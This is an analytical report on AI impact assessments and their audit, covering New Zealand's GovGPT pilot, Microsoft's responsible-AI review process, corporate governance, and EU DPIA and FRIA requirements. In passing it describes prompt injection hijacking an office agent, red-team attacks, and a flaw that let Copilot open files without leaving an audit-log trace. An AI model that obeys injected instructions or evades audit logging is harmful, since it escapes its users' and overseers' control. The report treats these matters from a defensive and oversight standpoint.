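Callaghan Innovation blacked out the stakeholder table. In its reply to Lensen, *Official Information Act 1982 request for information related to the GovGPT project* (2024), it relied on a section of the Act that protects the "free and frank expression of opinions" and judged that the public interest in disclosure did not outweigh that protection.

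Without this table, the public cannot tell whether the team identified other harms and left them out of the summary. But officials who expect to read their worst fears in a newspaper may stop writing them down, and an assessment is useful only if they are candid. An auditor bound by confidentiality could have read the table without publishing it.

### How much one example can show

GovGPT was a small pilot at a public agency. Callaghan Innovation reported that the chatbot took about 100 person-hours to build, so readers shouldn't expect its assessment to match one for a major commercial product. The team also did well to warn users to check answers against the original pages, and to plan a notice about the chatbot's limits that users would have to accept before starting.

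The released copy may also be a draft. The agency's list of documents dates it only "2024", and a signed version could exist, though Lensen's request page had no later version as of January 2026. The errors are therefore in the copy that the agency released when asked for its assessment, two days before launch, and the final document may have been better. One form from New Zealand also can't show how well Microsoft's own teams complete theirs.

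### How other people fill in these forms

Studies of practitioners, most of them small, suggest that GovGPT's problems are not unusual. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), Nahar, Yang and colleagues spent about 22 hours in 2023 observing meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation, and interviewed five staff. ("RAI" is short for responsible AI.) The organisation had templates, workflows and training, but its data scientists largely ignored the assessment templates. One developer would use them only if forced to. Another team filled them in afterwards, solely to show clients that it had complied. A data scientist working on a system design template skipped the sections on fairness and validation. The study covered only one organisation, and the researchers relied on notes because they were not allowed to record.

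People who take the exercise seriously tend to find the harms their form mentions. For *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, Johnson and Heidari (2023) divided 38 university students into teams of three or four, with roles such as product manager and user representative. Each team had one 80-minute class to complete a form from Microsoft, the Canadian government or the US government's Chief Information Officers Council. The teams assessed an imaginary video chatbot, either for general use or for interviewing job applicants.

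Afterwards, five students who had used Microsoft's form added stereotyping to their top concerns, and nobody who had used another form did. Several students with the US form worried about children, and only that form had a question about under-18s. Half the class changed their minds about which value was most urgent. Every group had a form, so some of the change may have come from discussing the product for an hour, but the differences between forms are harder to explain that way. The choice of form may also help explain why bias was the only harm in GovGPT's summary, since Microsoft's form has a whole table for fairness.

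Harms that build up slowly are easy to miss. *Risk Regulation of Generative AI*, a study of Australian agencies' trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, found that the safeguards depended heavily on users checking the output, as GovGPT's did. The agencies largely ignored Copilot's effects on teamwork and on people's long-term abilities.

Australia has also run the largest field test of the group. From September to November 2024, 21 government agencies tried a draft impact assessment on 43 uses of AI. An official who rated every risk as low could stop after three of the eleven sections, with an executive's approval, and 22 assessments ended there. Another 14 went further, but none finished the assessment or got through legal review, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Context, data and rationale*. The agency, which ran the pilot, suggested several reasons for the small number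 of difficult cases. Among them, the pilot was short, and officials may have known too little about AI to recognise elevated risk, and so rated some uses too low.

In 43% of survey responses, participants named the risk assessment as particularly challenging. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Findings and recommendations* attributes part of the difficulty to an instruction to rate each risk after allowing for safeguards. Officials had to judge the risk and the safeguards at once, which made subjective or inconsistent ratings more likely. The GovGPT team may also have allowed for safeguards if it answered "no" with its disclaimers in mind. The Australian agency now plans to focus on the level of risk before safeguards are applied.

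In about two-thirds of the pilot's 23 survey responses, participants said the form identified risks that existing procedures would have missed, and in about four in ten they reported a change to the project. These figures reflect participants' own opinions of the process, and the pilot did not examine whether their answers were right.

### Would two people give the same rating?

Different people often rate the same harm differently. *Farsight* (2024), which presents a tool that alerts people to possible harms while they prototype an AI application, had three of seven raters score each of 895 distinct harms for likelihood and severity on a four-point scale. Average agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is about what chance would produce. With agreement this low, a "high" or "low" rating in an assessment depends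 largely on who wrote it.

Clear criteria seem to help assessors agree. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors used a published rubric to score the strength of security controls from 0 to 3. They agreed exactly on 18 of 30 scores and were within one point on 29. Their kappa was 0.73, using the same kind of weighting as in *Farsight*. Most disagreements arose where the only evidence was a written description, with no separate file or setting to inspect.

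The two results are not directly comparable, since it is easier to judge whether a control exists than how badly a stranger might be hurt. Even so, an auditor of an impact assessment should ask for the test log or configuration file behind a claim, because a well-written paragraph about a safeguard is the kind of evidence on which two careful assessors disagree.

### When a language model drafts the answers

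Teams can now ask a language model to complete the whole form. No published study seems to compare the accuracy of AI-drafted and human-drafted assessments, so the evidence is indirect.

The second half of the study by Nahar and colleagues comes closest. They built a system that uses language models to write short stories about harms from a practitioner's own product. In one, maintenance software delays repairs to a building's accessible elevator because hardly anyone uses it, and the elevator breaks down with a disabled employee inside. They tested the stories on 29 practitioners, most of whom had no special interest in responsible AI. Those who read the system's stories spent ten times as long identifying harms as those who read ordinary AI-written stories, and came up with five times as many new categories of harm.

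That is a large effect, but it measures effort and breadth, and a longer list may contain many harms that would never happen. The practitioners also did the thinking themselves after reading the stories, rather than accepting a model's draft. The quality of the prompting mattered too, since 78% of the new system's stories counted as surprising, compared with 35% of those produced with the simple prompts used in earlier research. A team that types one request into a chatbot may get the harms it would have thought of anyway.

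AI drafting could also make an auditor's job harder. The `[INSERT]` in the GovGPT form and the conflicting answers on T1 show an auditor where nobody finished the work. A language model would probably have supplied a plausible list of languages and made the two answers match, even if nobody had tested the languages or thought about the decisions, which would have given an auditor less reason to be suspicious.

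### What an audit could have caught

An auditor with only the blank template and the completed copy could have sent the GovGPT assessment back within a day. Those two documents are enough to reveal the wrong ratings, contradictions, missing harms and empty signature row. They also reveal a mismatch between the intended users, "anyone in New Zealand", and the source material, which was chosen for small businesses.

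An auditor would have learned more from the project's other papers. The team planned to retire GovGPT in December 2024, but Callaghan Innovation's public page gave the end of the pilot as 2 February 2025. The assessment lists fluent spoken Māori as a possible future feature. In the draft terms of reference, *Term of Reference (ToR) Document* (2024), the agency had ruled out Māori speech for the pilot because Microsoft's technology was only about 75% accurate, a figure that would have been useful in the assessment. The design document says that restricting GovGPT to government text "ensures that we won't see false information presented as fact", but the assessment predicts some incorrect answers.

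To find out how many, someone would have had to use the chatbot. An auditor could have written 200 questions with known answers, put them to GovGPT in English, Māori and Samoan, and counted the errors in each language. The released documents mention testing but contain no results. An auditor with access and more money could do more, as the British government's tests of a similar chatbot show. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026) reports that 10,136 people asked it 23,838 questions in the first pilot, and that researchers watched 99 participants attempt five timed tasks each.

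Checking other claims would have required access to the computers behind GovGPT. Staff had copied much of the source material by hand, sometimes by saving web pages as PDFs, so an auditor would have needed to compare the stored text with the current websites to see whether it was out of date. The team decided against a privacy impact assessment, and the agency told the minister that there were no privacy risks because all the source material was public, which overlooked what users typed in. The team promised not to store this input, but also wrote that it would clear sessions daily, and it used a global version of OpenAI's GPT-4o because no Australian data centre offered the model. An auditor would have needed the system's settings and logs to find out what it kept, for how long and in which country.

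The promise not to store questions also limits what an auditor can check afterwards. By early 2025 the site displayed a message that GovGPT was no longer available, as Interest.co.nz reported in *Launched in September last year, the Government's AI chatbot for business, GovGPT*. If the agency kept that promise, an auditor starting then would have had no record of the questions people had asked and could not have counted how many received a wrong answer.

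## Internal review and the decision to release

The GovGPT form named two reviewers, but neither had signed the released copy. A large company can involve more people. At Microsoft, a product team's answers determine which rules apply, specialists examine the riskier products and can demand changes, and the company then releases many products in stages. Outsiders know about these steps mainly from Microsoft's own accounts, most recently its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026).

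Microsoft's re-engineered Responsible AI Standard has one chapter for AI the company builds and another for AI applications it gets from other companies. Each type of product has core requirements, and extra ones apply in particular scenarios, such as AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, or chatbots that hold long personal conversations. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped develop the new version.

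### Sorting products by risk

An employee answers "a small set of fact-based questions", and software then assigns requirements to the product. Microsoft wants people without expertise in responsible AI to be able to answer them. It doesn't list the questions, but for the hiring tool they might include whether the product ranks people and whether employers will see the ranking.

The impact assessment's three questions about sensitive uses depend on what a system "could" do, so they leave more room for wishful thinking than questions of fact. GovGPT's team answered "no" to all three, but would have had more trouble denying that one of the system's source pages came from the benefits agency.

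But the software relies only on the team's answers. If the hiring team describes its product as a search engine for CVs, the product may get the requirements for a search engine. Microsoft reports that it has added quality control to this step. It does not report how many products it checks or how often it finds one in the wrong group, an error rate that an auditor would want to know.

Microsoft teams submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI cases for expert guidance from July 2025 to June 2026. The figure for 2024 was more than 1,300, according to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025). The workload has clearly grown, but it is hard to tell what Microsoft is counting, because different parts of the 2026 report describe the 2,500 as cases submitted, features or products reviewed, and releases assessed. A project that a team submitted and then abandoned would be a case but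 not a release.

### What the specialists ask for

The hiring tool would go to the Office of Responsible AI for a sensitive-use review. Microsoft has received over 1,900 submissions for these reviews since 2019, including more than 450 in the year to June 2026. Over 30% of that year's cases involved agents or similar autonomous features, and nearly 30% were custom systems, most often for healthcare customers. Reviewers of custom systems may be under more pressure than usual because a customer is already waiting.

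The review team includes engineers, lawyers, social scientists and user researchers, and can consult a panel with expertise in areas such as human rights and privacy. A review ends in requirements that often go beyond those of the Standard. Microsoft has described several reviewed products:

| Product | A risk the team identified | What the team did about it |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Impression, which drafts summaries of radiology reports | The summary includes something the radiologist did not find | Left the feature off by default and made a radiologist approve each draft |
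| Copilot Voice, a spoken chatbot | It imitates a real person's voice | Blocked speech that strays too far from the preset voices |
| Copilot Health, which answers medical questions | It answers without knowing enough about the user | Made it ask follow-up questions |
| Copilot Cowork, an office agent | Hidden instructions in outside content hijack it | Made it flag suspected attacks and get the user's permission before sending or changing anything |

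These are sensible changes, but Smart Impression is the only case where Microsoft says the team was responding to the reviewers' requirements. The other teams may have planned their changes anyway. Microsoft also publishes few results. It reports that Copilot Cowork showed "a higher degree of resistance" to attacks and other problems, but gives no number and doesn't say what it was compared with.

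Microsoft gives better evidence for Phi-4, a family of small AI models that went through the general review for generative AI. In tests, one model inferred traits such as a speaker's personality or country of origin from their voice in 27% of cases. When the team added an instruction not to do this, the rate fell to 0.4%. Estimating residual risk requires this kind of before-and-after measurement. But Phi-4 is open source, so a developer who downloads it can leave the instruction out, in which case the rate may be closer to 27%.

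The specialists work alongside the product team. For Copilot Voice, they coordinated the adversarial testing, helped design the measurements, and helped write the user documentation that they also reviewed. This probably produced a safer product than an outsider's checklist review would have. But their review is not an audit, even an internal one, because they share in the work.

Microsoft says in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) that its AI Red Team, which is independent of the product teams, manually attacks high-risk products to find their weaknesses. Developers generally do this themselves for other products, and the company reviews their work when it assesses whether a product is ready to launch. The Red Team carried out just over 100 operations in 2025. There are thousands of generative AI cases a year, so developers presumably attack most products themselves.

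### Who can stop a release

Microsoft does not name the person or committee that gives final approval. For two image generators, it says only that "assessment teams" looked at the results at every release checkpoint. The Phi developers worked with responsible AI experts to decide when their models were "sufficiently safe" and compared them with similar models already on the market. That comparison is useful, but it does not show that the models are safe enough, because their competitors may not be.

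The Responsible AI Council oversees the whole program. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer and head of AI, lead the council. It meets quarterly, which is too rarely to approve ten cases a day. Its other members are corporate vice presidents from engineering, sales and other parts of the business, so some of them run the divisions that build and sell the products. They have the power to carry out decisions, but they also have an interest in releasing products. A committee of the board of directors gets regular updates on the program's progress.

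The 2022 Standard left decisions on some sensitive uses to the Office of Responsible AI, but Microsoft's 2026 account doesn't explain what happens if a vice president wants to release a product and the office objects.

A few rules leave less to negotiation. Microsoft does not allow teams to deploy another company's AI application for a use in one of its restricted categories. In its Frontier Governance Framework, Microsoft has also promised to pause the development and deployment of a highly capable model if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce. The framework covers dangers such as help with making biological weapons, so this promise would not apply to a biased hiring tool.

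The new Standard also partly fills a gap in the 2022 form by requiring teams that deploy another company's AI application to document, where appropriate, the residual risk and their reasons for going ahead. For products that Microsoft builds itself, the report describes the aim as reducing risks "to an acceptable level" but does not explain who decides what is acceptable.

Microsoft publishes the total number of cases its reviewers handled, 2,500, but not how many releases they refused, delayed or changed. Every product in the 2026 report's detailed case studies reached users.

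A strict review process could still refuse very few products, because teams that expect a refusal may fix the product or drop it first. It would be more informative to know how many products had to change before release and how often an executive overruled a reviewer than to know the number of refusals. Microsoft could publish both figures without naming any products.

### After the release

A release often begins with a small group of users. Microsoft offered Copilot Cowork through an early-access program in late March 2026 and made it generally available in June. Copilot Health went first to selected adults in the United States, the population the team had studied in its user research. Reviewers can use the early stages to check whether safeguards work outside the laboratory, as long as someone is prepared to hold back the next stage if they don't. The team behind a customer-service agent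 on Microsoft's websites, for example, halts deployment if the agent misses its quality targets.

Microsoft learns of problems after release partly through its Security Response Center, which received over 11,000 submissions in 2025 and escalated more than 600 to full AI safety or security cases. This process is better at finding some kinds of harm than others. Microsoft reported that every AI incident in 2024 involved malicious use and none resulted from a malfunction or from ordinary use. That may be reassuring, or it may reflect who files reports. Job applicants wrongly rejected by an AI system usually don't know it, so they are less likely to file a report than a security researcher who breaks into a chatbot and may get a reward for reporting it.

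Logs can help find harms that nobody reports, but they can have gaps. Outside researchers discovered that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in the standard audit log of Microsoft's office software, so an auditor who relied on that log alone would have missed the problem. Microsoft searched more than 90 million entries in a second set of records, found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw to harm customers, and then fixed the log.

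### How other companies decide

Microsoft is unusually large and has had an AI standard since 2019. For a wider view, Berrick (2024), in *AI Governance Behind the Scenes*, drew on a workshop, interviews and other meetings with more than 60 companies. Berrick works at the Future of Privacy Forum, a US nonprofit, and many of the companies were its members. They typically take four steps, though not always in this order:

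1. They start an assessment because of a law, a new product or a business risk.
2. They gather information about the model and the system around it.
3. They weigh the risks and benefits of the particular use.
4. They choose safeguards, test them and decide whether to go ahead.

Many companies repeat the assessment at different stages, such as before development and around launch. Some use one assessment for several similar products because they can't keep up with the number of new ones. The companies have no clear rule for what counts as similar. A hiring tool and a promotion tool might share a model and most of their code, but the promotion tool could harm people who already depend on the employer for their income.

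The companies had no common way of handling high-risk cases. Several had committees with members from legal, security, privacy and ethics teams, and senior executives, perhaps including the chief executive, may make the final decision. The companies also disagreed about who should set a company's risk appetite, meaning how much risk it is willing to accept. Some named the board, others the risk managers or the general counsel's office. One company had no tolerance for cybersecurity risk but would accept some risk in lending to teenagers.

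Berrick also found that reviewers may struggle to block a project. Because companies are under pressure to adopt AI, risk managers who advise that a use is very risky may meet resistance, and leaders may tell them to concentrate on safeguards instead. The discussion is then about how to release the product rather than whether to release it. The file from such a review could list many mitigations and look excellent without recording that the risk manager had wanted to stop the project.

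This matters more because companies often can't tell whether the mitigations work. Berrick gives the example of a chatbot that produces far fewer stereotypes in tests after its developers add safeguards. Real users may behave differently from the testers, so the improvement may not last. Some harms also have no standard measure, and people disagree about what counts as a stereotype.

Companies that buy AI may also find that their suppliers can't or won't explain how a model was trained. An employer assessing the hiring tool might have to rely on a salesperson's answers. Some buyers look less closely at well-known suppliers, which saves time but assumes that the supplier has assessed the buyer's particular use.

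The study is good evidence of what companies find difficult, since they spoke anonymously and had little reason to invent problems. It is weaker evidence of how common each practice is, because Berrick writes of "some" or "many" companies without giving numbers, and the participants were probably more interested in AI governance than the average company. The findings also come from the companies' own descriptions, not from a comparison of their files with their products.

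### The Bing test in India

Even a well-designed review cannot catch risks in a product that skips it. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint "deployment safety board" that was supposed to check new models for major risks before public release. In 2022, Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine in India without getting the board's approval. That version used an early form of OpenAI's GPT-4, which had not yet been released.

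Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, made this public two years later in an interview with the *New York Times* (Roose, 2024). He said the board found out through reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider rollout. In his experience, safety measures such as the board rarely seemed to slow anything down.

Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first told the newspaper that the tests in India had not used any OpenAI models. After the article appeared, he said that "more research" had shown that Bing "did run a small flight", or trial, that mixed in results from the early model. He confirmed that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand, but said they had received approval later.

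Late approval is better than none, but people in the trial had already used the model by then. The false denial is also worrying because, if Shaw answered in good faith, Microsoft's records were too poor for its own spokesman to find out quickly which model it had tested on the public.

An auditor who began with the safety board's files would probably have missed the trial, because nobody had submitted it to the board. To find it, the auditor would have had to start with a list of everything running on Bing and check whether each item had been approved. Similarly, an auditor who samples completed impact assessments can learn whether teams fill them in well, but not how many products have no assessment.

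OpenAI's directors seem to have learned of the test by chance. Board member Tasha McCauley heard about it informally after a board meeting, according to the Indian news site Madhyamam Online's summary of a later *New Yorker* investigation. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, described the breach as "kind of completely ignored".

This was one small trial, and Microsoft has since added requirements for generative AI and software that tracks whether teams complete them. These should make it harder to skip a review by accident, but it is less clear that they would stop an executive determined to skip one, or that the public would find out. Kokotajlo was willing to lose shares worth about $1.7 million because he would not sign an agreement never to criticize OpenAI. The company later promised to drop such clauses and pointed out that employees could raise concerns through an anonymous hotline. Microsoft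 updated its own whistleblower process in the year before its 2026 report, partly to cover concerns about AI.

### What internal audit adds

Some of the companies in Berrick's study divide the work into "three lines of defence". The business unit that wants the product manages the product's risks. Compliance and risk staff check the business unit. Auditors check whether both are doing their jobs.

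An internal audit department differs from a review team mainly in whom it reports to. It takes its findings directly to the board of directors, so a vice president who dislikes them can't simply bury them. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, examine how this could work at the companies that build the most capable AI models. The chief auditor would propose a plan based on the company's largest risks, the board would approve it, and the auditors would examine some combination of three things:

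- **The model**, such as whether tests for dangerous abilities reflect how it really behaves.
- **The systems around it**, such as access controls, monitoring and the response to incidents.
- **The company's decisions**, such as whether release rules work and who can override them.

Auditing the model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it costs the most and goes out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways around safeguards. Auditing how the company makes decisions is cheaper, and the findings stay valid for longer. Such an audit might have caught the Bing trial if the auditors had checked live tests against approvals. But OpenAI's auditors would have needed access to Microsoft's records, which a joint safety board does not automatically provide.

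None of the three is specifically an audit of impact assessments, but an internal auditor would be well placed to do one. She could read the hiring tool's whole file, interview the engineers and find out whether a risk manager had advised against the release. An outside auditor would have to negotiate for each of these.

Annual audits can be too infrequent to keep up with model releases. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, so a company audited once a year could release three between audits. They suggest more frequent or continuous checks for risks that change quickly, though these checks would take more of developers' time.

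Their proposal is also largely untested at these companies. They found little evidence that outside checks of the leading AI developers went beyond particular models and security controls to cover how the whole company manages risk. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI may encourage more company-wide checks. Companies that sign it must make someone responsible for checking how they manage the most serious risks and reporting the results to the board or an equivalent body, though they can choose their own staff for the job.

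Internal auditors are more independent than the review team, but they lack the independence from the company that matters to the public. The company pays them, and its board approves what they examine. Hiring an outside firm may reduce the pressure on individual auditors, but the audit is still a first-party one. If the auditor discovered that the team behind the hiring tool had never run the age tests it described, the directors would find out, but an employer about to buy the tool would find out only if the company decided to tell its customers.

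## Impact assessments required by law in Europe

A European employer that buys the hiring tool has its own duties under EU law, so it cannot leave the assessment to the seller. Since 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any high-risk use of personal data. From December 2027 the EU's AI Act will also require some organisations to write a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). The Act places separate duties on the company that developed the tool.

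### The data protection impact assessment

Article 35 of the GDPR makes the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, responsible for the data protection impact assessment (DPIA). An employer that uses an AI system to rank applicants is a controller. The system's developer usually only handles the data on the employer's behalf and has to help with the employer's DPIA. But if the developer trains its model on old applications for its own purposes, it is also a controller and may need a separate DPIA.

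A controller must write one when its plans are likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. Three kinds of processing always count:

- automated evaluation of people, such as profiling, that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects
- large-scale use of criminal records or of sensitive data, such as health records
- large-scale, systematic monitoring of public places

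The hiring tool fits the first description if recruiters rely on its ranking. National regulators also publish lists of other cases, and in 2017 they jointly issued nine warning signs. A DPIA is usually necessary if any two are present. The hiring tool has at least three, since it scores people, uses new technology and can keep someone from getting a contract. An employer therefore has much less freedom to decide what counts as "high-risk" than a company following ISO's guidance.

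The DPIA must contain at least four things:

1. a systematic description of the planned processing and its purposes
2. an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate
3. an assessment of the risks to the people concerned
4. the measures planned to deal with those risks and to demonstrate compliance

Company forms rarely cover necessity and proportionality. To address them, an employer using a hiring tool would have to explain, for example, why the tool needs applicants' dates of birth, or why it keeps rejected applications for five years when the employer filled the job in a month.

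The employer must also get advice from its data protection officer, if it has one, and seek the views of applicants or their representatives "where appropriate". That is more than Microsoft's form requires, but the employer decides when seeking those views is appropriate. The employer must review the DPIA when the risk changes.

Until recently, each country's regulator had its own form for data protection impact assessments, or none. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national regulators together, announced a common form in *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026). The draft, *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026), starts with the organisations involved, then covers the data, the purposes and any secondary uses. Public consultation ran until 9 June 2026. The EDPB expects every national regulator to adopt the final form or make its own compatible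 with it.

#### When the regulator has to see it

If the DPIA shows that a high risk would remain despite the planned safeguards, Article 36 requires the controller to consult the regulator before processing the data. The regulator then has eight weeks to give written advice, or up to fourteen in complex cases, and it can prohibit the processing.

The GDPR guarantees that an outsider will see a DPIA before launch only if the controller itself rates the remaining risk as high. An employer that rates it "medium" can go ahead without showing the DPIA to anyone outside. Microsoft's questions about sensitive uses have the same weakness, but under the GDPR a controller that gets a DPIA wrong can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

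The Spanish consumer organisation CECU (2025) describes data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) as often minimal, with no public disclosure or participation. CECU campaigns for stricter rules, so it is not neutral, but few outsiders can contradict it because controllers don't have to publish their DPIAs.

The GDPR may soon change. EU member states have announced their position on a bill to simplify EU data law (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reported on 22 October 2026 that negotiations with the European Parliament would come next (*EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). The bill is separate from the AI law that took effect in July, despite the similar name.

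### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the AI Act applies to far fewer organisations. The amended text, reproduced in *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, covers deployers, the organisations that put an AI system to use. It requires a FRIA from two groups:

- Public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, need one for almost any high-risk use listed in Annex III of the Act. The list includes hiring, education and policing. Critical infrastructure is the exception.
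- Any organisation needs one if it uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance.

A city council would therefore need a FRIA for the hiring tool, but a supermarket would not, even though a wrongly rejected applicant loses just as much in both cases. A bank would need one to score borrowers but not to rank job applicants. All three would probably still need a DPIA.

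A FRIA has six elements, which the city council might complete like this:

| Element | Invented answer for the hiring tool |
|---|---|
| The deployer's process | Recruiters sort applications with the tool and then read the top 30 |
| Period and frequency of use | About 40 vacancies a year for three years |
| People and groups likely to be affected | Applicants, including older people and people with career gaps |
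| Specific risks of harm to them | The tool ranks qualified people over 50 too low |
| Human oversight | A trained recruiter also reads 30 applications picked at random |
| What happens if harm occurs | Applicants can complain, and the head of personnel can switch the tool off |

The developer of the hiring tool could not have written most of these answers, because it doesn't know how many vacancies the council has or who handles complaints. The complaint mechanism is particularly useful, since applicants otherwise have little chance of getting a bad ranking corrected.

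The six elements in Article 27 also don't include a comparison with alternatives, an estimate of the remaining risk or a rule for abandoning the project. Some voluntary methods go further. CECU credits HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method, with a "stop option", and the Dutch government's FRAIA with a strong culture of reflection. However, CECU warns that FRAIA can become superficial without a facilitator.

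The Act also does not clearly require consultation. *Proposing PaFRIA*, which sets out a participatory way of doing a FRIA, notes that Recital 96 suggests involving stakeholders. Recitals explain a law but do not create duties, so the council could complete its FRIA without consulting any applicants.

The council must finish the assessment before it first uses the tool, and must update the assessment when it considers any part out of date. In similar cases it may rely on an earlier FRIA or on an existing impact assessment by the developer. This saves work, but a council that copies the developer's list of harms is relying on a company with a financial interest in the sale.

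#### Telling the authority

The deployer must then send the completed template to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the AI Act. The only exemption covers certain systems that an authority has allowed onto the market early for exceptional reasons, such as public security. The authority should therefore receive nearly every FRIA, whereas a data protection regulator sees few DPIAs.

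But Article 27 does not require the authority to read the FRIA, reply to it or approve it before the council starts using the tool. The penalty for skipping an FRIA is also uncertain. The Act sets maximum fines for breaching a deployer's general duties under Article 26 but not for skipping the FRIA, so in most cases the penalty will depend on national law.

#### How it builds on a DPIA

Most organisations that write a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) will also have a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) for the same system. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27* reproduces the original wording, under which the FRIA "shall complement" the DPIA where the two overlap. The 2026 amendment lets the deployer copy parts of the DPIA into the FRIA or refer to them.

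That should spare the council from describing its hiring process twice. But the authority could receive a FRIA that refers to section 3 of the DPIA without including that section, and it would then have to ask for the DPIA before it could judge either document.

The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* by DPD en xarxa, a network of data protection officers in Catalonia, combines a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) and a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) in 64 pages. It begins with a shared description of the data, the AI system and the organisations involved. The DPIA part then covers topics that are mostly missing from companies' AI impact assessment forms: the legal basis, consent, children's data, storage limits, accuracy, the opinion of the people concerned, and their rights to see, correct and erase their data.

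### Which dates apply now

The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of its high-risk rules. Six days before that, European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them. Its preamble blames late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The dates are now:

| Date | What starts |
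|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including the FRIA and the developer's risk management |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

A developer that sells even one copy of a hiring tool before 2 December 2027 can keep selling the same model to private employers afterwards without meeting the high-risk rules, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. The exemption also covers deployers, so a bank that uses an unchanged older credit-scoring system would apparently not need a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). The exemption gives developers a reason to release before the deadline, although many AI products change so often that they may not stay exempt for long.

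The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the Act, has published only a draft FRIA template. The draft came out on 16 November 2026 and is open for comment until 15 January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. It turns the six elements into questions, and a separate notice explains who must complete it and when. The office also invited deployers to try the draft on their own systems, which should reveal confusing questions before the form becomes compulsory.

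The EU's fundamental rights agency, FRA (2025), found that many people who develop, sell or use high-risk AI do not know how to assess risks to fundamental rights systematically. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) set out the key elements of a model template more than two years before the Commission published its draft of the official template. A later guide for EU-funded researchers, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), also covers participation, but it is not official EU guidance.

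### What the developer must do

Under Article 9 of the AI Act, the developer of a high-risk system must run a risk management process instead of writing a FRIA. The process continues for as long as the system is in use. The developer identifies known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. It then reduces them through design where it can, adds safeguards for those it cannot remove, and gives deployers the information and training they need.

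Article 9 is stricter than Microsoft's 2022 form in two ways. The developer must test the system against measures and thresholds it set beforehand, so choosing the hiring tool's age-gap limit after seeing the results would break the law. The developer must also judge the remaining risk acceptable, for each hazard and overall. However, the law does not specify how large an age gap is acceptable, so the developer decides.

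The article also covers only risks that the developer can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. For example, the developer can warn an employer against giving recruiters ten minutes to fill each post, but it can't hire more recruiters for the employer.

A European standard on AI risk management, prEN 18228, should eventually add detail. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the drafting group finished a draft in December and sent it to the Commission ahead of a public enquiry. The draft covers fundamental rights as well as health and safety, and explicitly considers the needs of vulnerable people.

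#### Conformity assessment

Before selling a high-risk system, the developer must also complete a conformity assessment, which confirms that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most of the uses listed in Annex III, the developer does this itself, without an outside inspector. It checks its own quality management system and technical documentation, signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the product. The hiring tool would go through this internal procedure.

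Among the listed uses, only biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, can require assessment by an outside body, as the European Union confirms in the preamble to the 2026 amendments. Even then, a developer that fully applies the official standards may be able to assess the system itself. High-risk AI in products such as medical devices follows the assessment procedure for that product, which often, but not always, involves an outside body.

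A CE mark on the hiring tool would therefore show that its developer had declared it compliant. A buyer who knows the mark from other products could easily assume that a laboratory had tested the tool.

A developer may also conclude that its system is not high-risk. The Act exempts some listed systems that perform narrow or preparatory tasks, such as handling files. FRA warns that such systems can still harm people if their output is wrong, and that a broad reading of the exemption could create loopholes. The hiring tool could not use the exemption because it profiles people, and the Act always treats listed systems that do so as high-risk.

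A developer that claims the exemption must write down its reasoning and enter the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendments deleted the database field for a short summary of that reasoning, so readers will see which exemption the developer claimed but not its reasons. Authorities can still ask for the full reasoning.

### What an employer can reuse from a company form

A developer that shares its own impact assessment would save an employer a lot of work. The table uses Microsoft's 2022 form as the typical company form.

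| Part of the company form | Use in a DPIA | Use in a FRIA | What the employer must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and intended uses | Description and purposes | Background to the deployer's process | How its own staff will use the tool |
| Release dates | Little | Little | How long and how often it will use the tool |
| Stakeholders | People at risk | Affected groups | Groups among its own applicants |
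| Harms, limitations and failures | Risks to people | Specific risks of harm | Local risks, with their likelihood and severity |
| Human oversight | A safeguard | Oversight measures | Who will do it, and with what training and time |
| Data requirements | Part of the description | Background only | Legal basis, storage periods, and rights of access and erasure |
| Mitigations | Planned measures | Part of the response to harm | Internal responsibilities and a complaint procedure |
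| No field | Necessity and proportionality | No separate element | For the DPIA, reasons why it needs the processing and these data |
| No field | Views of the people concerned, where appropriate | A suggestion in a recital | Conversations with applicants or their representatives |
| No field | Remaining risk, which can trigger consultation | No separate element | Its own estimate once the safeguards are in place |

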